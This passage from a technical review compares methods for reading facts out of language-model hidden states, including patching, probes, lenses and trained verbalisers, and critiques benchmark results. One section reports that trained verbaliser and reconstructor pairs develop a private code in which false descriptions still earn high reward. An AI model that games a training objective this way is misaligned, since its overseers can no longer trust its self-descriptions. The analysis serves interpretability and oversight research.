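| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned starting matrix | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

The inspected model did better than a model almost nine times its size. Li, Guo and colleagues attribute this partly to *privileged access*, meaning that a model can use its own internals to explain itself in ways other models cannot. (This differs from the privileged information defined earlier.) A plainer explanation is that the copy already uses the right coordinates, so its layers can process the inserted vector more or less as it is, while another model must learn to translate it using a limited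 number of examples.

Two rows of the table support the plainer explanation. Llama-3-8B, a different but closely related model, did about as well as the inspected model. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the researchers also fitted the conversion matrix in advance to map the small model's states onto the large model's states for the same text. This step used no descriptions, yet it closed 84% of the gap on new directions, 56% on whole states and 39% on differences. The remaining gap could be due to privileged access, or to one matrix per layer being too simple a translation. In either case, models would explain their own computations more accurately than other models do, which is the hypothesis as Li, Guo and colleagues word it.

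A more elaborate translator leaves a smaller gap. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) turn a single state from the inspected model into 64 vectors that the decoding model uses as embeddings. They first train this translator to make a frozen decoding model write out the text that led to the state. They then train the translator together with a small set of weights added to the decoding model, using about 950,000 questions and answers.

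The factual questions come from Wikipedia. For example, the state might come from the sentence "Bacqueville is a commune in the Eure department in Normandy in northern France", and the question is which country Bacqueville is in. The answer is in the text, so the test measures how well the state preserves what the model has just read, not what it learned in training. The table gives the overlap with the right answer (ROUGE-L) for states from Llama-3.1-8B.

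| Task | Llama-3.1-8B decodes | Qwen3-4B decodes |
|---|---|---|
| Specific facts | 0.295 | 0.265 |
| Classification | 0.286 | 0.289 |
| Gist of the text | 0.264 | 0.270 |

Changing the decoding model made it harder to read specific facts but hardly affected the coarser tasks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that small alignment errors do more damage to details. That is plausible, but model size may also contribute, since the Qwen model is about half as large and they found that reading facts benefits more from a larger decoding model than classification does. Another possible reason is that classification depends less on the state. Without any state, the added weights still improved classification substantially because they had learned what such answers look like, but reading facts remained weak.

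Size can even outweigh the advantage a model has in reading its own states. Averaged over all the tasks, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters scored 0.296 on Llama's states, slightly above Llama's own 0.286. Two language models judged a sample of 50 factual answers and rated 64% to 70% at least partly right about the topic, but only 24% to 30% at least partly right about the details.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set a stricter condition for privileged access, that nobody could work out the answer from the input alone. They applied it to self-report experiments without trained explainers. In one, the prompt contradicts a fact the model knows, for example by making Rome the capital of France. The model has to predict, from worked examples, how strongly its hidden states favour each answer. A linear probe that saw only the input embeddings of "France" and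 "Rome" matched or beat the published results for both models tested. A trained explainer sees a vector instead of the text, but a hidden state at "Spain" can still reveal the name. If the inspected model describes that state best, it may only be better at recognising the name.

### Descriptions trained by reconstruction

All the methods so far need a suitable text for every training vector. A *natural language autoencoder*, developed by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic, reduces this need by using two models. One, the verbaliser V, writes a description z of a state h. The other, the reconstructor R, reads only the description and tries to produce the original vector. Training minimises the average squared error:

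L = E[ ‖h − R(z)‖² ], with z sampled from V(h)

The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the inspected model, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that h comes from. The verbaliser receives h in place of a placeholder's embedding and produces a description. The reconstructor processes this description and applies an affine map to its state at the last token to reconstruct h. The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression, but the verbaliser's output is a choice of words, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train it by reinforcement learning. The reward is higher when the reconstruction error is smaller, and a penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting away from readable text.

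An untrained copy produced nonsense, so they added a first stage. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise many snippets of text, then trained the verbaliser to write each summary from the state at the end of the snippet and the reconstructor to do the reverse. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

where h̄ is the average state. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The first stage reached 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. Over the same training, the descriptions became better at conveying things that a state should contain, such as a user's occupation when the conversation implies it.

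Because the verbaliser isn't asked about currencies, a mention of the euro would be better evidence than an oracle's answer to a direct question. But its descriptions are short, and training doesn't reward it for including facts that don't help the reconstructor.

### Good reconstruction and false statements

The loss measures how far apart two vectors are, not whether the description is true. Suppose the reconstructor turns "Spain, which uses the euro" into (1.9, 1.1), while the toy state for Spain is (2, 1). The squared error is 0.02. If "Spain, which uses the peseta" gives the same vector, its error is also 0.02, so training does not favour the true description. Training could even favour a false one, because if "Spain, which uses the yen" gave exactly (2, 1), the verbaliser would get the highest reward for writing "yen".

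Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions' claims about the input text. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about the theme were right, but only 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. For example, the verbaliser's description for a passage on Korean historical records included a particular chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, but that check isn't available when reading a single entity state. Deleting a true claim also tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too unreliable to test individual claims.

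These figures come from checking the verbaliser's claims only against the text. If the text is "Spain borders Portugal", a claim that it mentions the euro counts as false, even if the hidden state encodes the euro. The test therefore measures how often the verbaliser invents things, but not how well it reports stored facts.

In an independent robustness study, researchers retrained autoencoders of this kind for Qwen2.5-7B, changing only the texts used in the first stage. For one version, they told Claude to write false statements about each snippet. After reinforcement learning, that autoencoder explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normally trained one, although only 0.7% of its claims were true. The normal one's share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning, even as its reconstructions improved.

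Reinforcement learning did remove material that was useless for reconstruction. When the experimenters ended every starting description with a call to destroy Carthage, the sentence disappeared within 100 steps. The false descriptions probably worked so well because they almost always quoted the last token of the text correctly. An autoencoder whose starting texts described only that token still explained 67% of the variance. At an entity state, the last token is the end of the name, so a verbaliser could probably get a good reconstruction by repeating "Spain" and inventing the rest.

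Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, examined the claims one by one. Let r(z) be the quality of the reconstruction from description z, scaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto calls a claim c *grounded* if replacing it with a false alternative lowers the quality by more than a threshold τ:

r(z) − r(z with c replaced) > τ

A claim is grounded if the reconstructor relies on it. A grounded claim can still be false, and the fact it describes may be absent from the hidden state.

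In small models trained on template stories, many claims were grounded but false. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The verbaliser placed her at a market with a mirror, but the reconstruction still scored 0.94. Replacing "market" or "mirror" lowered the score by 0.10 or 0.11, while replacing "Mia", which was correct, lowered it by only 0.01. The verbaliser and reconstructor had developed a private code in which wrong words helped specify the right vector. This happened in all five standard training runs. When Dingeto gave the descriptions to a separately trained reconstructor, the share of coded claims that were grounded fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect.

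The same pattern appeared in Pythia-160M, a small model trained on real text, where 48% of the stated words were grounded but only 6% were true of the passage. A grounded "peseta" in a description of the state at "Spain" might therefore reflect something in the vector without showing what the model has learned about Spain's currency.

A publicly released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B had a different fault. Its reconstructions scored 0.84, but Dingeto found that only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded. The true share may be higher, since in a check with topics known to be in the state, the method detected only 28% of cases. Still, paraphrasing the descriptions lowered the score only to 0.75, while masking their content words lowered it to 0.04. The reconstruction seems to depend on the general subject, so the verbaliser could name almost any currency for Spain without lowering the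 score much.

Dingeto's remedy is to train the inspected model itself, adding linear predictors that force it to keep chosen content easy to read from its hidden states. In Pythia-160M, this raised the share of true words from 6% to 44%, but a newly fitted probe still recovered the content more precisely than the verbaliser did. Researchers can't use this method to find out what an existing model has stored, because the extra training changes those states.

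## Direct comparisons of the readouts with each other and with trained probes

Dingeto's probe recovered content from a hidden state more precisely than the verbaliser did. An earlier comparison by Ghandeharioun and colleagues mostly favoured patching, which required no training. On half of the relations they compared, patching gave the right attribute far more often than a trained probe did. Such results depend heavily on what counts as a right answer and on how many labelled examples the probe is trained on.

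### Patching against a probe

Ghandeharioun and colleagues used GPT-J and the relations dataset. They kept a fact only if the model, prompted with the subject's name, wrote the attribute within the next 20 tokens. For each remaining fact, they sampled five Wikipedia passages that mention the subject, cut each to at most 20 tokens, and took the entity state from the result. The main comparison covers 12 relations and 1,453 examples.

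For patching, they used the attribute prompts described earlier. For the probe, they fitted a logistic regression at each layer, which picks one of the attributes in its training data. They tested it by three-fold cross-validation, in which they split the examples into three parts and tested on each part after training on the other two. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the layers the states came from.

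| Relation | Probe | Patching | Significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and country of origin | 5.1 | 63.8 | Patching |
| Company and chief executive | 5.0 | 47.8 | Patching |
| Task and the tool that does it | 10.1 | 48.1 | Patching |
| Fruit and outside colour | 35.5 | 71.0 | Patching |
| Country and currency | 17.7 | 51.0 | Patching |
| Substance and phase | 73.8 | 91.9 | Patching |
| Product and company | 58.9 | 63.2 | Neither |
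| Star and constellation | 17.5 | 18.4 | Neither |
| Fruit and inside colour | 37.4 | 38.0 | Neither |
| Athlete and position | 75.9 | 72.2 | Neither |
| Athlete and sport | 53.8 | 46.3 | Neither |
| Object and superclass | 65.6 | 54.8 | Probe |

The last column comes from a t-test that pairs the two methods' accuracies layer by layer. Neighbouring layers hold very similar states for the same examples, so their accuracies are not independent measurements. The test shows that a gap persists across layers, but it is much weaker evidence that the gap would persist for other countries or companies.

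The probe had very little training data. Six of the 12 relations have fewer than 40 examples, so for those relations it trained on at most 26 at a time, while a GPT-J state has 4,096 numbers. More examples would help with some relations but not with others, such as a company's chief executive. A probe can name that person only if they also appear in the training data as the head of another company. Few people run two companies, so a score of 5.0 is almost no evidence of what the states contain.

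Ghandeharioun and colleagues report seven further relations in an appendix. The probe scored zero on all of them, including a country's capital, where patching scored 61.6, and its largest city, where patching scored 67.8. They attribute the failures to a shortage of training examples. For capitals, though, training on more countries would not help, because a new country's capital would still be missing from the probe's labels.

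The probe did best where many subjects share a few labels, as with sports, playing positions and superclasses. The gap on chief executives reflects which answers each method can output, not how much information it can extract from the hidden state. A fairer test would compare the methods only on labels in the probe's training data. Alternatively, the probe could predict the answer's output vector instead of a label, as the fitted map in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* does, so that it could also return answers missing from that data.

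### Twenty-eight attempts at each answer

The scoring rule also favours patching. The probe gives one answer per state, while patching gets one attempt for each of GPT-J's 28 insertion layers, and a hit at any of them counts. With 20 tokens per text, that is up to 560 tokens in which to find the word. If each attempt has a chance p of containing the right answer, and the n attempts are independent, then

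P(at least one hit) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1 and n = 28, the chance of at least one success is 95%. In a model with 32 layers, it would be 97%. With n = 28, a success rate of 51% for currencies would need a chance of only 2.5% per attempt.

Inserting the same state at layers 5 and 6 will often produce much the same text, so 28 real attempts amount to many fewer independent guesses. The hits also cluster in the early and middle insertion layers, which chance alone wouldn't produce. But the prompt could cause this clustering too. A prompt about currencies makes "euro" and "dollar" likely whatever state the researcher inserts, unless the insertion disrupts the text, as late insertions often do. A good check would be to insert the hidden state for Japan and count how often "euro" still appears.

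The problem is worst for relations with few possible answers. A substance is a solid, a liquid or a gas, so a model that named phases at random would almost certainly name the right one within 28 attempts. The 91.9% for phases may therefore be less impressive than the 47.8% for chief executives, where a lucky guess is unlikely. The probe would also benefit from this rule. The dataset has only 30 countries with currencies, so a probe trained on two thirds of them has at most 20 labels. With 28 guesses, it would name every currency it had seen in training.

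### A test without negative examples

All the facts in the comparison are ones that GPT-J produces when prompted with the subject's name. A state that only identified the subject could therefore score a hit every time, because the second run could supply the attribute. The experiment measures how often patching finds an attribute that the model knows. It included no examples where the readout should find nothing, so it doesn't measure false positives, in which patching returns the attribute from a state that lacks it.

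The results by layer fit this concern. Patching consistently beat the probe in the early layers, did as well or better in the middle, and had almost all its losses in the later layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues take the early advantage to mean that patching can extract information that linear methods can't decode. But early states also most resemble the typed name, and they leave the most recall to the second run. The experiment shows that patching is a convenient way to get an attribute out of a model, but gives little reason to prefer it to a probe for testing whether the attribute was in the state.

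### Letting the model finish without its context

One way to limit what the second run can add is to do without an inspection prompt. Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *iLens*, take a state and continue the model's own computation from that layer, but block attention to every other position. The state passes through the remaining layers alone, and the unembedding matrix then turns the result into a ranked list of tokens. If v(ℓ) is the state after layer ℓ of this isolated run, each layer computes

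u = v(ℓ−1) + w(ℓ) A(v(ℓ−1))

v(ℓ) = u + w(ℓ) M(u)

Here A is the layer's attention part, M is its MLP, and both include the usual rescaling of their input. With only one position, every attention head gives that position a weight of 1, so A reduces to a fixed matrix applied to the rescaled state. The factor w(ℓ) is 1 for the first 80% of the model's depth and then falls steadily to 0.01 at the last layer. This weakens the layers that turn a state into a prediction of the next word. If w were zero at every layer, the method would be the logit lens.

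iLens needs no training and no second text, and once the state is fixed, nothing else in the original text can affect the result. This removes an ambiguity in patching, where the inserted state mixes with the words of the inspection prompt. But the weights of the later layers remain in play, along with any facts stored in them. On the usual account of recall, the MLPs supply most of the attributes at an entity's name, and iLens leaves them running. The attention heads can contribute too. Geva and colleagues found heads whose weights alone link a subject to its attribute, and in the isolated run any such head acts on the state, though iLens weakens those in the last fifth of the layers.

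When "Spain" is at the start of a text, the state at that position has almost nothing else to attend to in an ordinary run, so blocking attention changes little. Starting iLens from the embedding would therefore be much like typing the word, and a hit for "euro" at a low layer wouldn't show that the state already contained information about the currency.

### The multi-hop comparison

Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared iLens with other readouts on five text tasks from Anthropic's study of the Jacobian lens. The multi-hop task is the closest to reading facts about entities. For example, to complete "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is" with "red", a model should first identify the planet as Mars. The readout has to find "Mars", which the prompt never mentions. The researchers included an *embedding lens*, which ranks tokens by how close their input embeddings are to the state,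 but left out the tuned lens because of its training goal. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the unstated entity was among the top ten tokens, averaged over layers.

| Model | Logit lens | Embedding lens | Jacobian lens | Patchscopes | iLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 11.3 | 3.1 | 24.5 | 8.7 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 14.0 | 2.1 | 30.9 | 9.6 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.8 | 3.6 | 11.5 | 7.9 | 25.4 |
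| Gemma3-12B | 14.2 | 0.1 | 20.1 | 9.8 | 27.9 |
| OLMo3-7B | 5.5 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 7.0 | 12.3 |

iLens came first in three of the five models. The Jacobian lens beat it in the other two, and in OLMo3-7B so did the embedding lens. With 50 prompts per task, the four-point gap in Qwen3.5-27B amounts to about two prompts at a typical layer. Over all five tasks and 18 models, iLens averaged 24.5% and the Jacobian lens 16.8%. No method found the entity at even a third of the layers on average, although the early layers pull these averages down because the model may not yet have worked out the answer there.

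iLens also tended to find the entity earlier. In Gemma3-12B, the entity first reached the top ten at an average of 42% of the model's depth with iLens, compared with 68% for the Jacobian lens and 78% for the logit lens. It would be a mistake to conclude that the model had identified Mars by that point. The state might hold only something like "fourth planet", and the MLPs above it could finish the job in the isolated run. Everything that iLens adds to the logit lens comes from the later layers, and the scores don't show how much of it is translation into output coordinates and how much is new recall.

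Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that weakening the MLPs in the last fifth of the model improved the multi-hop results, so the extra hits probably do not come from those layers. They could still come from the MLPs in the middle of the model. The researchers also chose the 80% threshold after trying several values on the same tasks, which may slightly inflate iLens's results, although they used one setting for all tasks and models.

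Patchscopes did poorly on the multi-hop task, in contrast to its results with attribute prompts. Banayeeanzade and colleagues used a single default inspection prompt for every task, so it was not specific to planets. On an arithmetic task, the same method scored 62.0, 62.0 and 61.9 in three Qwen models of different sizes, well ahead of the other readouts. The targets in this task include intermediate results, such as 5 for (2 + 3) × 4. The similarity of the scores across models suggests that they may depend largely on the inspection prompt. Ghandeharioun and colleagues' token identity prompt includes a number among its examples, and a prompt like that could push small numbers into the top ten whatever the hidden state contains.

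The same question applies to a larger comparison of patching with the logit lens. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) applied both to 8,864 steps of written reasoning from three models, to test whether the states already favoured the correct answer. At the middle layers, the two methods agreed on 75.6% of steps. In the remaining 24.4%, only patching found the correct answer, and the paper counts these as misses by the logit lens. But patching inserts the state into a second run of the model, and that run could work out an answer that the state didn't yet contain, for example by completing a sum whose terms were in the state.

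The same paper also tested a tuned lens in four settings. If the logit lens had missed answers because the middle layers use different coordinates, the tuned lens should have recovered some of them, but the two lenses agreed at least 99.2% of the time. This makes a simple mismatch of coordinates less likely, though the researchers fitted the tuned lens on only 30 examples. The answers could still be stored in a form that no linear map can recover, or be computed after patching.

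### How much a projection loses

Vocabulary projection turns a state into one score per token, and a person then reads only the top few words. Most of the loss happens in that last step. A linear probe on the complete list of scores multiplies them by some weights w, and

w · (W_U h) = (W_Uᵀ w) · h

The right-hand side is a linear probe on the state. In general, a linear probe on the state can also be written as a linear probe on the scores, because the vocabulary has far more tokens than the state has numbers, so the scores determine the state. This leaves out the normalisation step. In the toy example, the score for "Madrid" is twice the first number of Spain's state, and the score for "the" is equal to the second. These two scores are enough to recover the whole state, although "the" does not name a fact about Spain.

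Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured how many scores a probe needs in practice. They showed vision-language models computer-generated scenes and asked for one-word answers to questions such as "is there a blue sphere in the image?" They trained linear probes to predict properties of the scene from either the hidden state at the best layer or the final scores of the highest-scoring tokens. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The first two columns are accuracies, and the third is the average error in counting the other objects, where lower is better.

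| What the probe receives | Object's colour | Object's size | Error in counting other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Top 2 scores ("yes" and "no") | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| Top 30–40 scores | 0.84 | 0.73 | 1.51 |
| Fifteen times as many scores | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Baseline | 0.12 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

The few dozen scores that revealed the colour belong to candidate one-word answers, so a human reader would learn very little from their ranking. Similarly, if "euro" is absent from the top of a projection, we can infer almost nothing about whether the scores contain the currency in some other form. However, the model got the properties in this study from an input image rather than from its stored knowledge, so the figures don't show how much of such knowledge survives projection.

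The probes also had far more data than those in the patching comparison. Fedzechkina and colleagues found that accuracy in two tasks levelled off at around 5,000 training queries, although 100 were enough to beat chance. A probe trained on 26 countries is at a large disadvantage.

### Predicting how much a model knows

A readout can also ignore individual facts and estimate how many of them a model has. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, took 3,472 entities from PopQA and wrote an average of 5.3 questions about each. The share of questions that a model answered correctly was its score for that entity. For George Washington, for example, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model scored 0.67. They then ran the model on "This document describes" followed by the name, averaged the entity states from three neighbouring layers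 about three quarters of the way up, and trained a probe to predict the score:

predicted score = σ(θ · z)

Here z is the averaged state, θ is a vector of fitted weights, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. They trained a second version on the state's full vocabulary projection and a third on the 50 tokens that mattered most in the second.

On new entities, predictions from the hidden state had correlations of 0.58 to 0.68 with the true scores across six models, which accounts for between a third and just under half of the variation in scores. Correlations for the full projection were within 0.01 of these, as expected from the algebra above. Predictions from fifty tokens had correlations of 0.48 to 0.64. An entity's popularity, measured by views of its Wikipedia page, had correlations of only 0.25 to 0.32, so the probe was not simply detecting popularity.

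The 50 tokens may explain some of that success. "Senator", "Players" and "Movie" raised the predicted score, while fragments of words, numbers and abbreviations mostly lowered it. Gottesman and Geva interpret the first group as clusters of knowledge and the second as possible gaps, where the hidden state has little meaningful content to promote. But the probe could also be using only the entity's type, having learned that models generally do well on questions about politicians or films. An entity with a high value for "Senator" would then get a high score even if the model answered few questions about that politician correctly. Predicting scores among politicians alone would be a harder test.

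A fine-tuning experiment gives evidence on whether the probe tracks the model's knowledge or only the entity. Gottesman and Geva trained LLaMA2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one entity at a time, for 20 entities. The model's accuracy on the trained entity rose by an average of 0.16 and the accuracy predicted by the probe rose by 0.18, so the hidden state reflects new learning. Accuracy on other entities fell, but the probe's predictions for them hardly changed.

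A probe that relied on entity type would behave this way too, since fine-tuning doesn't change an entity's type. Gottesman and Geva suggest instead that the states still carried the facts and the later layers had stopped using them. They tested this on 85 entities for which accuracy had fallen from 0.50 to 0.24 while the probe's prediction had stayed about the same. They gave the fine-tuned model a question, took the subject's states from an intermediate layer, and inserted them at the second-to-last layer, so the states skipped most of the later layers. Average accuracy returned to within 0.01 of its original level. This is good evidence, independent of the probe, that much of the information was still available. But the entities were chosen because the probe and the answers disagreed, so the result doesn't show how common such cases are.

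The method can't identify which facts about an entity a model knows. Gottesman and Geva point out that it might predict that a model will be 55% truthful about Napoleon, but can't show that the model doesn't know which military academy he attended. For Spain, it could estimate how many questions the model will answer correctly, but not whether it will get the currency right.

### A probe against a verbaliser

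Dingeto compared a probe with a verbaliser on the version of Pythia-160M trained to keep 64 chosen words easy to read from its hidden states. The task was to tell from a hidden state which of these words had occurred in the recent text. The verbaliser named 29% of the words that had occurred. A probe gives every word a score, so a researcher can set its threshold to find the same share. At that threshold, about 80% of the words the probe picked had occurred, compared with 44% to 63% of those the verbaliser named, depending on the version.

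This comparison favours the probe about as much as the earlier one favoured patching. Dingeto had trained the model with linear predictors for these same words, and a linear probe detects the kind of pattern this training creates. The probe also had to classify only a fixed list of words, while the verbaliser had to write a description. Still, a follow-up suggests that much of the loss occurs when the reading model generates text. When Dingeto gave that model more capacity and trained it to register which words were present, a classifier on its internal state reached 0.79 to 0.81, while the text it generated from that state stayed at 0.56 to 0.63.

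Probes and vocabulary projection may both find little in an ordinary model. Dingeto took 316 false claims by the released verbaliser for Qwen2.5-7B and looked for the true value in the hidden states. At the layer the verbaliser reads, in the middle of the model, the true value was among the top 50 tokens in 4.7% of cases for a probe and 0.6% for the logit lens. Six layers later, near the output, the figures were 6.0% and 10.1%. These values were details of the text the model had just read, not facts it recalled about an entity.

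### What a hit and a miss are worth

The comparisons mostly report how often a readout finds something that the model knows. To use a readout as a test, we also need to know how often it returns the same word when the fact isn't in the state. The strength of a hit is the ratio of the two:

P("euro" | fact in the state) / P("euro" | fact not in the state)

In the currency results, patching finds the attribute 51% of the time and the probe 18%. If every state contained the attribute, these would be the methods' true-positive rates. For illustration, we use invented false-positive rates, in which patching also returns the right currency for 40% of states that only identify the country, and the probe for 2%. A hit would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 for patching and 9 for the probe. Starting from even odds that the state carries the fact, a hit from patching would raise the probability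 to 56% and a hit from the probe to 90%, so a hit from the probe would be better evidence despite its lower accuracy. A miss would be weak evidence for either method, with ratios of 0.82 for patching and 0.84 for the probe. Measuring the false-positive rate requires entities whose facts the researchers control, such as invented people.

Until such measurements exist for a readout, its design is the best guide to how its results could mislead. The table uses the example of reading "euro" from the hidden state at the name "Spain".

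| Readout | What a hit supports | Why it might miss a fact that is there |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The state points towards "euro" in output coordinates, as a fact about Spain or as a likely next word | The layer uses other coordinates, or other words rank higher |
| Jacobian lens or LRE | A linear version of the later layers turns the state into "euro"; the matrix may hold part of the fact | The later layers are too curved, or a lens that isn't told the relation favours more salient facts |
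| iLens | The state and the later layers produce "euro" without other context | The model needs the question before it brings up the currency |
| Patching with an attribute prompt | The state tells the model enough to answer, which may be only the country's name | The prompt, the layer or the length of the vector is wrong |
| Trained verbaliser | The decoding model connects the state with "euro", perhaps through its own knowledge | It described something else, or lost the detail in writing |
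| Trained probe | The state has a pattern that goes with "euro" in the training countries, which may be only that they are European | The label is missing from the training data, or there were too few examples |

Disagreements between readouts can help show where an answer came from or why a readout failed. Suppose a probe was trained on many examples of every currency and works well on other countries. If it fails on an early state of "Spain" while patching gives "euro", the currency probably came from the second run. If the probe succeeds on a late state and patching fails, the patching is more likely to be at fault, since it tends to fail on late states.

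## Can the same answers be had without the hidden state?

One way to check a readout is to test how well the decoding model does without the hidden state. Li and colleagues ran this control on six relations from the relations dataset. They gave the model, as ordinary text, a short passage that mentions the subject, such as a fragment about the New Zealand fifty-cent coin, followed by the prompt that the readouts use, in this case "The official currency of x". If the model answers correctly as often as the readouts do, a high score on this benchmark can't show that a readout found anything in the state beyond what the text contains.

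### Text in place of the state

Li and colleagues compared this text-only control with two readouts, using the same model to produce and decode the states. The first, a verbaliser trained on the LatentQA data, receives the states of all tokens in the text. The second, Patchscopes, receives only the last token's state and, as in the earlier comparison with a probe, counts as correct if inserting the state at any of the layers tried produces the answer. The readouts' scores are averages over the first 15 layers.

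| Relation | Examples | Llama: text only | Llama: verbaliser | Llama: Patchscopes | Ministral: text only | Ministral: verbaliser | Ministral: Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country and currency | 128 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Food and country | 36 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Athlete and position | 1,344 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
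| Athlete and sport | 1,088 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Product and company | 864 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Star and constellation | 176 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Average | | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the text-only control and the verbaliser tie at 0.64 when each relation has equal weight. When each example has equal weight instead, the verbaliser leads by 0.71 to 0.66, because it did better on athletes' positions and sports, which make up two thirds of the examples. In Ministral-8B, the control leads under both weightings.

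The control probably understates what the models can answer from text. Without further training they tend to write long replies, while the verbaliser has learned to answer briefly, and the scoring rule covers only the first 20 tokens. The Patchscopes scores are also unstable. When Li and colleagues reran the Llama experiment with the jobs in sequence instead of in parallel, which should make no difference, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.49. Small gaps between Patchscopes and other methods in this study therefore mean little.

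### What a tie can show

Li and colleagues argue that a readout with access to privileged information should do better than a model given only the text. But in these tests the decoding model starts as a copy of the inspected model. If the state at "Spain" contains "euro", a copy that reads the word "Spain" will normally compute much the same state and answer "euro" too. If the state only identifies Spain, the copy can supply the currency from its own weights. We would expect roughly equal scores in both cases, so the tie shows that the benchmark can't distinguish between the two cases, not that the verbaliser failed to use anything in the state.

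Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives a general form of this argument. Let T be the text, H the model's hidden states at all layers and tokens of that text, θ its weights, and Y the answer to some question about it. The text and the weights determine the states, and the text can be recovered from the states, so

I(Y; H | θ) = I(Y; T | θ)

Someone who has the inspected model's weights can compute anything in the states from the text. A decoding model with different weights can learn more from the states than from the text, because the states also carry information about the inspected model's weights, such as a fact it learned in fine-tuning. The equation covers only how much information is available, so some facts might still be easier to get from the states than from the text. But the equation does explain why a test that uses a copy of the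 inspected model and well-known facts was unlikely to produce a large gap.

The verbaliser does need some information from the states. Li and colleagues also trained Ministral to read Llama's states, and it averaged only 0.08 on the six relations, compared with 0.68 when it read the text. For a text about paella and the Balearic Islands, it gave the dish's country of origin as Japan. Ministral was given the questions and could answer most of them when it read the text, so it apparently couldn't get even the subject out of Llama's states. A model that can't identify the subject does badly on this benchmark, so Llama must get at least the subject from its own states to score 0.64.

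### Rebuilding the text from the state

Li and colleagues next tested whether the states preserve the text well enough to account for the readouts' scores. They trained *inversion models* on 8.8 million passages from MS MARCO, a public collection, to reproduce a text from its states at layer 15. They applied these models to the texts for the six relations, which were not in the training data. They then gave the rebuilt text and the question, but not the hidden states, to an ordinary Llama model.

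The text rebuilt from the states of all tokens was nearly identical to the original, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share. The better of two inversion models scored 13 when given only the last state. It usually kept the form of the sentence but changed the names, so that "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

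The table gives the results for Llama. The first two columns of scores use the states of all tokens, and the last three use a single state.

| Relation | Verbaliser | Rebuilt text, all states | Patchscopes, any insertion layer | Patchscopes, one pair of layers | Rebuilt text, one state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country and currency | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Food and country | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
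| Athlete and position | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Athlete and sport | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Product and company | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Star and constellation | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

With all states, the rebuilt text matched the verbaliser's average of 0.64 but scored eight points lower on positions and on sports. Information lost in rebuilding may not explain this gap, because the result depends heavily on which model answers. When Li and colleagues gave the same rebuilt text to a Llama model fine-tuned on the LatentQA questions, that model scored only 0.39 on sports. In Ministral, the rebuilt text did better than the verbaliser overall, 0.68 to 0.61.

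With one hidden state, inversion did at least as well as Patchscopes on currencies, foods and products, but clearly worse on positions, sports and constellations. A likely reason is that inversion gets names wrong. In one text, it reconstructed "Percy Snow and Eric Snow" as "Michael Swan and Joe Swan", and an invented name can't be used to look up an athlete's position. Stars often have catalogue names, which must be even harder to reconstruct.

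These shortfalls don't establish that Patchscopes gets something from the state that the inversion model misses, because Patchscopes had 32 attempts at each answer, one per insertion layer, and inversion had one. When Li and colleagues allowed only one source layer (15) and one insertion layer (the lowest), the Patchscopes average fell from 0.38 to about 0.10. On sports it fell from 0.73 to 0.16, well below inversion, and on constellations the two methods were about equal. Part of the fall may come from a poor choice of layers, since the lowest layer doesn't normally receive a state from the middle of the model. The verbaliser did almost as well with layer 15 alone, averaging 0.61.

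The experiment shows that the hidden states keep enough of the text to support most of these answers. It does not show whether the verbaliser gets its answers by recovering that text. A more direct test would compare errors example by example, because a verbaliser that depends on recovering the name should fail on the texts whose names are hardest to recover.

### The objection to activation oracles

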